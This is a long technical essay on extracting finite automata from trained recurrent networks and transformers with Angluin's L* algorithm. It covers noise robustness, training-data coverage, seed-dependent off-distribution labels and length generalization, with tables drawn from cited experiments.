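The training data also included every short string. Even if Giles and colleagues balanced accepted and rejected strings, the 500 shortest of each must include all 255 strings of up to seven symbols. Any dead state within seven symbols of the start was therefore reached by at least one correctly labelled training string. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) state a similar condition in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Their networks classified strings of any length correctly after training on accepted and rejected strings, provided there were enough examples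 to determine the language.

### The seven Tomita languages

The usual benchmark for extraction is a set of seven small languages that Tomita published in 1982:

| | Accepted strings | States | Dead state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | yes |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s | 5 | yes |
| 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 | yes |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | no |
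| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by 3 | 3 | no |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any group may be empty | 5 | yes |

Weiss and colleagues trained one recurrent network with a hidden size of 50 on each of seven languages. Six of the seven networks reached perfect validation accuracy within ten epochs (passes through the training data). The network for language 6 reached 78% after 100 epochs, so the researchers changed the learning-rate settings and trained again until they had a network with perfect accuracy. L* then recovered all seven targets exactly, each in under a second. Random search for counterexamples also worked on all seven, taking about ten seconds each.

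The result shows that L* can recover a dead state from a network's outputs, as it did for five of the seven languages. The training data helped, because the labelled random walks entered the dead states. For language 1, a 0 was rarer at the start of a string than later on, but many training strings still entered the dead state and stayed there. The result does not test whether extraction removes errors, since the researchers extracted only from networks without known errors.

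A perfect test score does not guarantee this outcome, as the email network in the previous section showed. Testing whether L* can correct a teacher's errors requires a teacher whose errors are known exactly.

### Adding noise to a known automaton

*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues, 2023) reports this test without a neural network. They took a random automaton A, added noise to get a device M, let a learner query M, and checked whether the learned automaton E was closer to A than M was. The automata had 20 to 60 states and up to about 20 letters. The learner was Kearns and Vazirani's variant of L\*, which adds one state per counterexample, and they stopped it after 250 rounds.

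They define the distance d between two languages as the probability that a random word belongs to one and not the other. To draw a word, they stop with probability 0.01 before each letter and otherwise add a random one, which gives an average length of 99. Their main measure is the *information gain*:

gain = d(A, M) / d(A, E)

A gain above 1 means that learning removed some of the noise, and a gain below 1 means that it made things worse. The researchers tried three kinds of noise on ordinary random automata:

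- Output noise flips the label of each word with a small probability p. The flip is permanent, so the device always gives the same answer for the same word.
- Input noise replaces each letter of a word with another one with probability p, then returns the original automaton's label for the altered word.
- Counter noise gives each letter a whole-number value, adds up the values in a word from some starting number, and accepts every word whose total is zero or less, in addition to the words the original accepts.

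The distances below are percentages of random words:

| Noise | Device to original | Learned automaton to original | Learned automaton to device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, p = 0.01 | 1.0 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| Output, p = 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Output, p = 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Input, higher level | 0.92 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Input, lowest level | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 |
| Counter, highest level | 1.24 | 2.59 | 2.05 |
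| Counter, lower level | 0.079 | 0.108 | 0.064 |

With one label in a thousand flipped, learning removed almost all of the noise. But when one in a hundred was flipped, the learned automaton disagreed with the original more than twelve times as often as the noisy device did. It disagreed just as often with the device, so it described neither of them accurately. The change occurs at roughly 0.25% for output noise and between 0.1% and 0.5% for input noise.

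A rough count suggests why the learner amplifies noise once it exceeds some level. An automaton with 40 states and ten letters has 400 arrows, and the learner needs at least one label to place each. About four of those labels will be wrong at an error rate of 1%, compared with 0.4 at 0.1%. A random word of 99 letters has about a one-in-five chance of using any particular arrow, so one wrong label that misplaces an arrow can cause the automaton to misclassify many other words.

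Even at low noise, the learner rarely stops at the original automaton. With both parameters at 0.005, as here, the formula for random equivalence checks gives a sample of about 6,600 words for the fortieth check. At a noise level of 0.1%, about seven of those words have flipped labels, so the check almost always rejects the correct 40-state automaton, and the learner then adds states for individual errors. In a separate experiment at this noise level, the final automata averaged 67 states, although the originals had at most 60. Ye and colleagues reduced the average to 45, with almost no change in the gain, by saving the automaton every ten rounds and returning the smallest saved version that almost agreed with the final one.

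A more thorough equivalence check can therefore be a disadvantage for someone who wants the target, because it finds the network's errors and L* has to build them into the automaton. Someone who wants a description of the network needs the check to find those errors.

Counter noise behaved differently at every level. The gain stayed between 0.48 and 0.72, and the learned automaton was always closer to the device than to the original. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the structure of counter noise, which, unlike random flips, follows a rule that the learner approximates along with the original.

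A theorem supports this by showing that, with probability 1, no computer program can list the words that a device with output noise accepts. For any fixed language, the probability that the device agrees with it on n given words is at most (1 − p)ⁿ when the noise level p is below one half, which shrinks to zero as n grows. There are only countably many programs, so the probability that any of them matches the device is also zero. A similar result holds for input noise if the original automaton meets a mild condition. The theorem cannot be the whole explanation, since it applies equally at a noise level of 1%, where learning made matters much worse.

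Ye and colleagues leave noise from trained networks to future work, and their results are not especially encouraging for such networks. A network is a program, so its errors are structured in the sense of the theorem. Some errors may still act like random noise for L*, for example if they depend on tiny deviations in a long computation. The number of errors also matters. The best-trained group in Omlin and Giles's experiment had an average error of 0.84% on short strings, above the level at which learning stopped helping in Ye and colleagues' experiments, although the targets and test words differ too much for a close comparison. The oversized automata that L* extracted from imperfect recurrent networks in the previous section also resemble the high-noise results more than the low-noise ones.

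In another test, the original automaton rejects every word that starts with aaa. The device accepts each such word with probability one half and agrees with the original on all other words. On average, the device is as far from the original as from an alternative automaton that accepts all words starting with aaa. Ye and colleagues report that the learned automaton was nearer to the original than to the alternative in every group of runs.

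The published figures for this test may be unreliable. The column headings use the symbol for the noisy device where the text discusses the learned automaton. In every row, the distances to the original and to the alternative add up to less than the distance between those two automata, which is impossible for distances of this kind. Even if the reported direction is right, independent coin tosses are an optimistic model of a network's behaviour in a dead state, because a network computes all its labels with the same weights and so may accept every string that starts with aaa.

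### Training on accepted strings only

The language 1* (Tomita's language 1) shows what happens when a network answers consistently but wrongly in the dead state. Suppose that a network labels every string correctly. L* queries the empty string (accept), 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). No prefix in S has the row "reject", so L* adds 0 to S and queries 00 and 01, both of which the network rejects. The table is now closed and consistent:

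| Prefix | Followed by nothing | State |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | start |
| 0 | reject | dead |
| 1 | accept | start |
| 00 | reject | dead |
| 01 | reject | dead |

L* has found the target with five queries and no counterexample. Suppose the network trained only on accepted strings. These strings and their prefixes contain no 0s, so training never included 0, 00 or 01. L* inferred the target's dead state entirely from the network's labels for those three strings.

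The training data also labeled every string "accept", so a network that accepts every string fits it perfectly. When L* queries that network on the empty string, 0 and 1, it gets "accept" each time, and its table is closed after those three queries. The result is a one-state machine that accepts everything. Preferring small automata doesn't help, because this machine is the smallest automaton that fits both the network's answers and the training data, and it is smaller than the target.

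This happened with the transformers that Adriaensen and Maene trained on strings of 1s. The table below adds their results for other languages, again after training on accepted strings only, except in the last column, which gives the recovery rate after training on both accepted and rejected strings. As before, accuracy and fidelity refer to the last ten positions of the test strings. The second column counts the arrows of the target automaton that accepted strings can use, which follows from the definition of each language. The table omits the results for (01)* because the paper's table and text disagree about them.

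| Language | Arrows used by accepted strings | Accuracy | Fidelity | Target recovered | Recovered with both kinds of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1* | 1 of 4 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Strings starting with 1 | 3 of 6 | 0.417 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Brackets nested up to two deep | 4 of 8 | 0.000 | 0.621 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a row of two squares | 4 of 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
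| Position on a row of three squares | 6 of 6 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 4 of 4 | 0.471 | 0.517 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the two languages about squares, each symbol moves a marker one square left or right, and a move past the edge leaves it in place. Like Parity, these languages have no dead state. L* recovered the target in eight of nine runs on these three languages and in none of the nine runs on the three languages with a dead state.

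Judging by the last column, the training data is the likely cause. When the data included rejected strings, the same kind of transformer learned 1* well enough for L* to recover it in all three runs. For brackets, the transformers trained only on accepted strings gave such irregular answers that every extraction ran out of time.

The networks seem to have learned the rule for strings that start with 1, but not the dead state. On average they labelled the first 42.667 positions of a test string correctly, out of 101 including the start symbol. That average is what we would expect if they labelled all 101 positions correctly on the 41.7% of test strings that start with 1, and only the first position correctly on the rest (0.4167 × 101 + 0.5833 × 1 = 42.67). Within the part of the language that training covered, the rule carried over to strings three times as long as any in training. Strings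 starting with 0 fell outside that part, and the networks kept accepting them.

A network that rejects in the dead state would fit the data equally well, so fitting the data is not why the transformers accept there. Adriaensen and Maene suggest a link to work by Hahn and Rofin (2024), who found that transformers are biased towards functions of low *sensitivity*, where changing one symbol of the input seldom changes the output. In the language of strings starting with 1, changing the first symbol always changes the label. Changing a symbol never affects the output of a network that accepts every nonempty string, so the bias would favour the version without a dead state.

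The account fits 1* less well. On a string of thirty-two 1s, changing any symbol would change the correct label, so the target is highly sensitive there. But changing one symbol can change the label only if the string has at most one 0, and hardly any strings of 32 symbols do. Averaged over all strings of that length, 1* is almost as insensitive as the language of all strings. The bias can explain the result only if sensitivity on the training strings counts for more than the average. A simpler explanation may be enough for this language, namely that every training label was the same and the networks learned to give that label.

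Parity is as sensitive as a language can be, since changing any symbol changes the label. L* still recovered it in two of three runs, because the prefixes of its accepted strings include both accepted and rejected strings. A preference for low sensitivity may therefore determine the outcome when the data don't, while enough data can override that preference, at least on short strings. Adriaensen and Maene leave further tests of the account to future work.

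### What the training data must cover

The observation table shows which labels have to be right for L* to return the target. If the network is to get those labels from training, the training data must do three things:

- reach every state of the target, including the dead state;
- use every arrow, meaning every symbol from every state, including the arrows that enter the dead state and those that stay in it;
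- label enough continuations to show that states with the same label differ, as the suffix 1 does for the prefixes 0 and 1 in (01)*.

The training sets for the Tomita languages did this with long random walks labeled at every prefix, and those of Giles and colleagues did it by including every short string. Accepted strings alone are enough only for languages without a dead state. Large alphabets make the second requirement harder to meet, especially for strict formats such as email addresses, where most arrows lead to the dead state.

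If the target has a dead state, the training set needs rejected strings that enter it in each possible way and then continue, with labels showing that no continuation leads back to acceptance. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee that L* will find the target. The Parity data used every arrow, yet one extraction in three failed because the network was wrong on strings that L* or its equivalence check tried. L* may also find the target when coverage is incomplete, since a network may happen to reject strings that reach a dead state missing from its training data. The extracted dead state would then match the target, but not because of the training data.

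## The case that answers far from the training data are arbitrary

When a network is trained only on accepted strings, whether L* finds the correct dead state depends on how the network labels strings that begin in a way no accepted string can. On the arbitrary reading, the training data don't settle how to classify these strings, so the network's answers are an accident of training.

To make this claim testable, we call a network's label for a string arbitrary if it changes when we retrain the network with a different random seed, or change some other incidental choice, while performance on the training distribution stays the same. The seed initializes the random number generator, which determines the network's initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. Nobody chooses a seed for its effect on the label of a string like 1101.

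The test is to train several networks that differ only in their seeds, keep those that perform equally well on the training distribution, and query them all on the same off-distribution strings. If their labels differ, the label any one extracted automaton gives depends on the seed. If the labels agree, the cause is something the networks share, such as the data or the architecture, but the shared label can still be wrong for the target language.

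A few networks can also agree by luck. If each label were a fair coin toss, three networks would agree on a given string a quarter of the time, and ten would agree one time in 512. Testing more strings doesn't necessarily help. If each network either accepts all strings with an impossible beginning or rejects them all, testing a thousand such strings provides no more evidence than testing one, and only adding networks makes the test stronger.

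### Five automata that fit the same labels

There is good reason to expect disagreement. Suppose the training set for (01)* contains every word of the language, with the correct label for every prefix: accept the empty string, reject 0, accept 01, reject 010, and so on. Consider an automaton with two states, A and B. It starts in A, which must accept because the empty string is in the language. Since 0 is rejected, a 0 must lead from A to B, and B must reject. Since 01 is accepted, a 1 must lead from B back to A. Longer words repeat the same loop and add no further constraint.

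That leaves two transitions free, from A on a 1 and from B on a 0. Each can lead to either state, which gives four automata. The table compares them with the three-state target:

| From A on 1 | From B on 0 | Accepted strings | 1 | 00 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to A | to A | all except those that end in an odd run of 0s | accept | accept | accept |
| to A | to B | the empty string and all that end in 1 | accept | reject | accept |
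| to B | to A | all of even length | reject | accept | accept |
| to B | to B | those with an odd number of 1s after the last 0, or an even number of 1s and no 0 | reject | reject | accept |
| to the dead state | to the dead state | (01)*, the target | reject | reject | reject |

All five automata fit the training data perfectly. They differ only on strings that never occur in training, such as 1, 00 and 11. As with 1*, choosing the smallest automaton rules out the target.

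A network can also behave in ways that no small automaton does. There are 31 binary strings of up to four symbols, and the training data includes labels for five of them. The other 26 can be labeled in 2²⁶, or about 67 million, ways.

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about language models. Training and testing measure a model by its loss, an average penalty over strings from the training distribution. A prefix that never occurs adds nothing to this average, so two models can have the same loss and still continue that prefix differently. Very rare prefixes cause a similar problem, since mistakes there add almost nothing to the loss. A few rejected strings in a large training set may therefore do little to constrain the network's answers.

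They demonstrated this on the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave transformers eight-symbol prompts with an a after a b, so no continuation could put the string in the language, and checked whether the completed string at least had equal numbers of a's and b's. With ordinary training, 43.7% of completed strings did, averaged over 20 seeds. They also trained one model with extra helpful data and another with extra poisoned data. All three reached the same minimal test loss but performed very differently on the broken prompts.

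This proves that test loss cannot detect the difference, but it is not a seed test, because adding poisoned data is not an incidental choice. The average of 43.7% also doesn't show whether the networks behaved alike, because it could come from twenty networks that each balanced 43.7% of the prompts or from a mixture of networks that balanced nearly all of them and networks that balanced almost none.

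*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke to the training of language models. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same results for those numbers and 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. The paper concludes that a model based only on finitely many past uses cannot capture which of the two a speaker means. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) makes a related point about a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, whose answers may fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well.

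If two candidate rules for an acceptor disagree about 11, we can query the network on 11 and eliminate one. But L* collects only finitely many labels, so some quus-like rule will always fit them all.

### How much seeds matter in practice

The count of automata shows only that it is possible for equally good networks to give different answers. Machine learning researchers often call this problem *underspecification*, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues do in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

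More recent experiments come closer to the seed test. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. Neither affected accuracy on the training distribution, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar inputs to a similar degree. In a plurality of the models, the effect was at least 10%, and the largest difference was above 90%.

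A difference that large means one network was right on more than 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and another was right on fewer than 10%. If there are only two possible labels, as for an acceptor, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so neither network can be guessing. Both behave systematically, and the seed determines which behaviour we get. An automaton extracted from either network might look equally tidy, so a tidy automaton is not evidence against the view that the answers are arbitrary.

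*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found a similar pattern in transformers trained on addition with the digits reversed. Five seeds shared one dataset, which included the main task at lengths up to 16 and related tasks at lengths up to 32. Accuracy on the main task was stable up to length 16 but varied widely between 17 and 32, where only the related tasks provided training examples. Beyond 32, it stayed low. The seeds mattered most where training gave partial support. (Low accuracy beyond 32 does not show that the networks agreed there, because a sum has many wrong answers.)

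Disagreement can also increase gradually as examples become rarer. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens than for infrequent ones. Larger models diverged, then converged again late in training, but smaller models never reconverged. Infrequent tokens are still part of the training distribution, so this is indirect evidence about strings outside it.

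Some off-distribution labels do not vary across training runs. All three transformers that Adriaensen and Maene trained only on strings of 1s missed the dead state. These runs give no sign that the error depended on the seed, but three networks are weak evidence.

### When the teacher is a person

Meaningless queries were a problem for query learning before anyone tried L* on a neural network. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt by Lang and Baum in 1992 to teach a computer to recognize handwritten digits. Their learning algorithm constructed its own images for people to classify. A typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers were very inconsistent, and the attempt failed.

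The algorithm had worked in earlier tests with a different kind of teacher, in which Baum and Lang used an artificial target network with random weights to answer the queries. Query learning succeeded on problems where ordinary training from examples had stalled after 150 hours of computing time, with networks that fitted only 90% of the training data. The target network could label any input, and its label was correct by definition because the network was what the algorithm had to learn.

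Extraction with L* resembles both experiments. As in the digit experiment, the learner constructs whatever inputs it needs, and the network's training may give it no basis for labeling them. But a trained network always gives a label, and the same label each time. Angluin and colleagues call such answers *persistent* and point out that persistent errors are harder to handle, because repeating a query gives no new information. Lang and Baum could tell that something was wrong because people answered inconsistently, but a single network gives no such warning. The nearest substitute is to retrain the network on the same data with different seeds and check whether the resulting networks agree.

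Strings also differ from blurs in another way. A blur between a 5 and a 7 may have no correct label, whereas the target language (01)* clearly excludes 1101, even though the training data lack evidence for that answer. Someone who wants to recover the target is therefore closer to Lang and Baum's position with the digits, while someone who wants to describe the network is closer to their position in the earlier tests.

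### Irregular automata from bracket networks

Two networks trained by Weiss and colleagues show that a messy part of an extracted automaton is not always the arbitrary part.

The first example is the language model for three kinds of bracket. At first, L* produced automata that recognized more and more kinds of nesting, and after 128 seconds it had one with 26 states. The next counterexample was the balanced string [([])]. To accommodate it, L* produced an automaton with 47 states, many of which have no obvious role in recognizing the target language. One of the shortest strings that leads to a new accepting state is [([a]]), the unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepts.

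As a whole, this string is off-distribution. Its first six symbols, [([a]], cannot begin any balanced string, because the round bracket must close before the outer square one. But the first five, [([a], begin the balanced string [([a])] and are nested only three deep. The acceptor accepted the sixth symbol because the model gave it a probability of at least 0.01 after those five. Training covered predictions of this kind, and the correct probability was zero. The first error is therefore a small one on the kind of input the model was trained on, and only the predictions after the sixth symbol are extrapolation.

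Correcting the error would have reduced the training loss very little. If a model wrongly gives a probability of 0.01 to one impossible symbol and is otherwise perfect, its loss at that position rises by −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, whereas the average loss of the model here was about 1.7. A probability slightly above the threshold with one seed could easily be slightly below it with another, which would make this label arbitrary even though the mistake began on a familiar prefix. Weiss and colleagues extracted from only one model here, so their result doesn't show whether the label changes with the seed.

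The second network is the GRU that learned balanced round brackets mixed with letters from about 44,600 strings, roughly 60% of them balanced. Once L*'s automata handled brackets nested eight deep, the search for counterexamples found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. After that, the automata no longer matched balanced brackets up to any depth.

That unbalanced string is hard to call off-distribution. Its nesting is shallower than the 11 levels in the training data. The researchers made many of the rejected training strings by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters in balanced strings, so this procedure could have produced a deeply nested string with a missing bracket, though perhaps only rarely at that depth.

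Weiss and colleagues attribute the error to overfitting, meaning that the network learned accidental features of its training examples. If they are right, the label results from fitting those examples too closely. It could still be arbitrary in the sense defined above, because the program generated the examples at random and another sample might have led to a different label. A seed test that kept the training set fixed could miss this, so the test should also vary the sample.

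### Weights, architecture and systematic answers

The network computes its label for 1101 from its weights, so the label is not random, and anyone with the same weights will get the same one. This supports the claim that the automaton describes this particular network. But the label can still depend on an incidental choice. On the arbitrary reading, such a label is not evidence about the target, or about the next network that the same procedure would produce.

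A stronger reply is that every architecture and training method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to arrive at some of the functions that fit the data more often than others. Reizinger and colleagues found that their transformers balanced 43.7% of broken prompts, and they credit inductive bias because nothing in the loss favored balancing them. If the bias is strong enough, all seeds will lead to the same labels even where the training data does not determine them.

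*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence for this, although only for longer strings. They trained transformers to track the states of automata for 125 regular languages, using words of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on words of up to 500. For each language they tried up to 1,000 random initializations, stopping once five networks had reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths. Their theory divides the languages by whether they can be expressed in C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting. The networks stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages that C-RASP can express, but on the rest their accuracy usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols.

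These results are for the best network for each language. If the best one failed, the others must have failed too, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain the failures on the second group. Success by the best network shows less, because the others may still have failed. The researchers also chose each model's size and learning rate by its accuracy on the longest strings, which again favours success. Still, the kind of language predicted the outcome far better than we would expect if only the seed mattered.

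The experiment tested new lengths, so its result may not apply to strings with impossible beginnings. Networks that share a failure may also assign different labels, because they can lose track of an automaton's state in different ways.

Inductive bias also makes it harder to say which training choices are incidental. Suppose every transformer trained on 1* accepted strings containing 0s, and every recurrent network trained on 1* rejected them. The label would be the same across seeds within each architecture but differ between the two. It would then be informative about transformers, but no more informative about the target than a label that changed with the seed.

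The claim that these answers are arbitrary is therefore best tested one transition at a time. For (01)* with positive-only training, this would take little compute. One could train ten networks from different seeds that fit the data equally well, then query each on 1, 00 and 11. If all ten reject all three strings, the dead state that L* finds is unlikely to depend on the seed. If they all accept 11 but differ on 1, the missing dead state is a stable result, while the transition from the start state on a 1 depends on the seed.

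## Whether trained networks apply their rule to strings unlike their training data

Networks trained from different seeds may label a string like 1101 the same way, but their agreement doesn't show why. They may have learned a single rule that they apply to familiar and unfamiliar strings alike. Their labels for unfamiliar strings would then be evidence about that rule, and L* could use them to recover it. If the networks instead behave differently on strings unlike the training data, their labels for those strings are weak evidence of what they learned from that data.

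How well a trained network applies its rule to unfamiliar strings depends on whether they are new in length or in pattern. The transformers trained on Parity failed on strings of new lengths. The transformers trained only on accepted strings that start with 1 handled new lengths but failed on strings that start with 0.

### How short strings can produce a finite automaton

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) explains in detail how a recurrent network's rule can come to work on strings of any length. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 hidden units on Parity, using all binary strings of up to ten symbols, about 2,000 strings. The network's error also fell to zero on much longer strings, up to the 10,000 symbols they tested.

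To see how this happened, they extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. They treated the state vector after each string as a state and merged states whose vectors were nearly equal, rather than using L*.

At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the initial weights were small. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorizing the data. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the tree had become a finite automaton, and the error dropped for strings of all lengths at once.

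The state vectors merge because nearby vectors produce similar outputs. The strings 1 and 111, for example, have the same correct Parity label, and they still do when the same symbols are appended to both. If the network is right after 1 and wrong after 111, gradient descent can fix the error by moving the vector for 111 towards the vector for 1, and nothing in the data pushes them apart again.

Van Rossem and Saxe model this with two nearby state vectors that training can move freely. In their model, the squared distance between the vectors at the end of training is

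d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs differ after the two strings, over all the continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of data. If the correct outputs always match, B is zero, so d² equals A if A is positive and is zero otherwise. Two vectors therefore merge only if the correct outputs always match and A is negative. More data, smaller initial weights and longer strings make a negative A more likely.

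The experiments fit this account. All 103,460 pairs of strings that merged agreed on every later output. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the initial weights, they found a sharp boundary between networks that labelled strings of 100 symbols perfectly and networks that did no better than chance, although all of them had fitted their training data. L* needs only five short strings to propose the Parity machine, so its queries could not distinguish a network that had learned the rule from one that had memorized a tree.

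A finite automaton can still be wrong on long strings. For example, it could track Parity for ten symbols and then accept every longer string. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that the learned automaton must match the target if the training data include every string no longer than the number of states in the target. This condition is not enough in general, because Parity has two states and the automaton above is correct on every string of up to two symbols. The number of states in the learned automaton also matters. In their Parity experiment, the learned automaton had many redundant states but reduced to exactly the two-state target, so it was correct on strings of any length.

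Random automata with up to seven states gave similar results. But the training set in the Parity experiment has every string of up to ten symbols, and so every short pattern, which means the experiment tests only new lengths. Merging helps with longer strings because they keep returning to state vectors that training has already shaped. It gives no reason to expect a correct label for a string whose beginning is absent from the training data, since that beginning may lead to a vector that no training string has reached.

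### When recurrent models reach unfamiliar states

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) traces failures at new lengths to the same cause. Recurrent language models such as Mamba often predict worse on texts longer than those in training. The paper's *unexplored states hypothesis* is that long texts produce state vectors that did not occur in training and that the model never learned to use. In one model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the spread of values in the state vector almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192.

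If the hypothesis is right, a model should improve when it trains from a wider range of starting states, even if the texts stay short. Training normally starts each text from a vector of zeros. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu instead started from the final state of a different text. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could process 128,000 tokens without their predictions getting worse.

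Training longer in the ordinary way had the opposite effect. One model handled long texts early on and began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times the standard recommended amount of text for its size. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that such models overfit to the states that arise during training.

This suggests that L*'s off-distribution queries are less risky when they lead to familiar state vectors than when they lead to unfamiliar ones. Anyone with access to the network can check which kind of vector a query produces. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiments measured average prediction error on text, which could stay steady even if the model stopped following an exact rule such as Parity.

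Recurrent networks can also follow exact rules over very long inputs. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic on a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data recorded the correct action at every step, but not the internal state of the procedure that produced it. From 25 worked examples of binary addition with at most three digits per number, a controller learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested.

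Papazov and colleagues also extracted finite-state controllers from the trained networks and proved that these controllers carry out the target procedures exactly. But their proof for the networks themselves needs extra assumptions, which they could support only by experiment.

### Why transformers lose a rule at new lengths

A transformer combines information from different positions through *attention* and has no running state to return to. Attention gives each position a score and averages the information from all positions, with weights proportional to e^score. The weights add up to one, so every additional symbol takes some weight from the others.

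Suppose a rule depends on one symbol, whose attention score is 5 points higher than that of every other symbol. In a string of n symbols, softmax gives that symbol a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 0.83 for 32 symbols, 0.60 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000. If the network was trained on strings of about 32 symbols, the layers that use the weighted average were trained with weights near 0.83 and may produce wrong outputs when the weight is 0.13.

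*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) points out that if the weights are bounded and the arithmetic is exact, the influence of any fixed number of recent symbols inevitably shrinks to zero as the string grows. The paper counters this by multiplying the part of the attention score that depends on recency by the logarithm of the position. If that part is φ, then at position i a recent symbol contributes in proportion to i^φ and the rest of the string in proportion to i. The recent symbol's share of the total therefore shrinks toward zero if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ equals 1, and grows toward one if φ is above 1.

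Position encodings cause a separate problem. Many transformers learn a vector for each position to track the order of symbols. If the longest training string has 32 symbols, the vector for position 33 is never trained. Theories of length generalization avoid this problem by assumption. In Izzo and colleagues' model, the position vectors repeat after a fixed period, and the part of the attention score that depends on distance is zero beyond a fixed range. Without such limits, no finite training length could determine what the model does at later positions.

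Parity is hard for transformers because it depends on every symbol. If attention spreads evenly, it computes the share of 1s in the string, and flipping one symbol changes that share by only 1/n, where n is the string's length. To compute Parity, the later layers must switch between "accept" and "reject" each time the share changes by that amount. The change is about 0.03 for 32 symbols and 0.01 for 100, so a function just steep enough for the training strings is too smooth for longer ones.

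*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a restricted version of Parity in which strings of a's and b's must contain an even number of a's and at most k a's in total. For any fixed k, C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section, can express this rule, so the usual hypothesis predicts that transformers will extend it to longer strings. In experiments, they fail to do so even at k = 50.

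Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that transformers might succeed after an enormous number of examples. The number of examples that their theory guarantees to be enough grows exponentially with k. For the simpler rule "more than k a's", it grows only polynomially, and transformers extended such rules much better in their experiments. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because these numbers are upper bounds and fewer examples might be enough.

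### When agreement on short strings settles everything

L* collects finitely many labels, and for finite automata, finitely many labels can determine all the others. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) show in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that two automata with at most n states each are equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols.

The proof pools the states of the two automata, at most 2n in total. The empty suffix separates these states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each time suffixes one symbol longer are allowed, either at least one group splits or no longer suffix will ever split a group. There can be at most 2n groups, so at most 2n − 2 rounds of splitting can occur. If the two start states are still in the same group after that, no string distinguishes the automata.

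For three states, this means checking the 31 binary strings of up to four symbols, and for ten states, it means checking the 524,287 strings of up to 18. But the result applies to a network only if we know that it behaves like an automaton with at most n states, and we rarely know that.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a similar lemma for transformers that have no position encodings and round every number to a value in a finite set F. If two such transformers give the same outputs on every string of up to C symbols, they give the same outputs on all strings.

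The proof uses the fact that each of these transformers is equivalent to an automaton that can stay in a state but cannot return to one it has left. Intuitively, each symbol a transformer reads adds to its stored activations, and nothing removes them.

Henry and colleagues combine two transformers into one loop-free automaton that enters a special state as soon as the transformers disagree. If a string reaches this state, deleting every symbol that left the automaton's state unchanged gives a string that visits the same states in the same order, so it also leads to a disagreement. This string is no longer than the longest chain of states in the automaton, which has length at most C.

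They give two formulas for C, and the smaller value applies:

- C₀ = r(L₁D₁|F|^(h₁+1) + L₂D₂|F|^(h₂+1)) + 1
- C₁ = the number of ways to choose |Σ| items from rL₁ + |Σ|

L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of layers in the two transformers, with L₁ the larger. D₁ and D₂ are the sizes of their internal vectors, and h₁ and h₂ are the sizes of their attention heads. |F| is the number of values that the arithmetic can represent, |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet, and r is a constant that depends on F.

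With 16-bit numbers and heads of size 64, the term |F|^(h₁+1) alone is 65,536⁶⁵, more than 10³¹³. The second formula gives a much smaller value when the alphabet is small. With two layers, a binary alphabet and an invented value of r = 1,000, it gives C₁ = 2,003,001. Checking every string up to that length is still impossible, since the number of such strings has about 600,000 digits. Henry and colleagues say that their bounds do not yet give realistic numbers for particular tasks.

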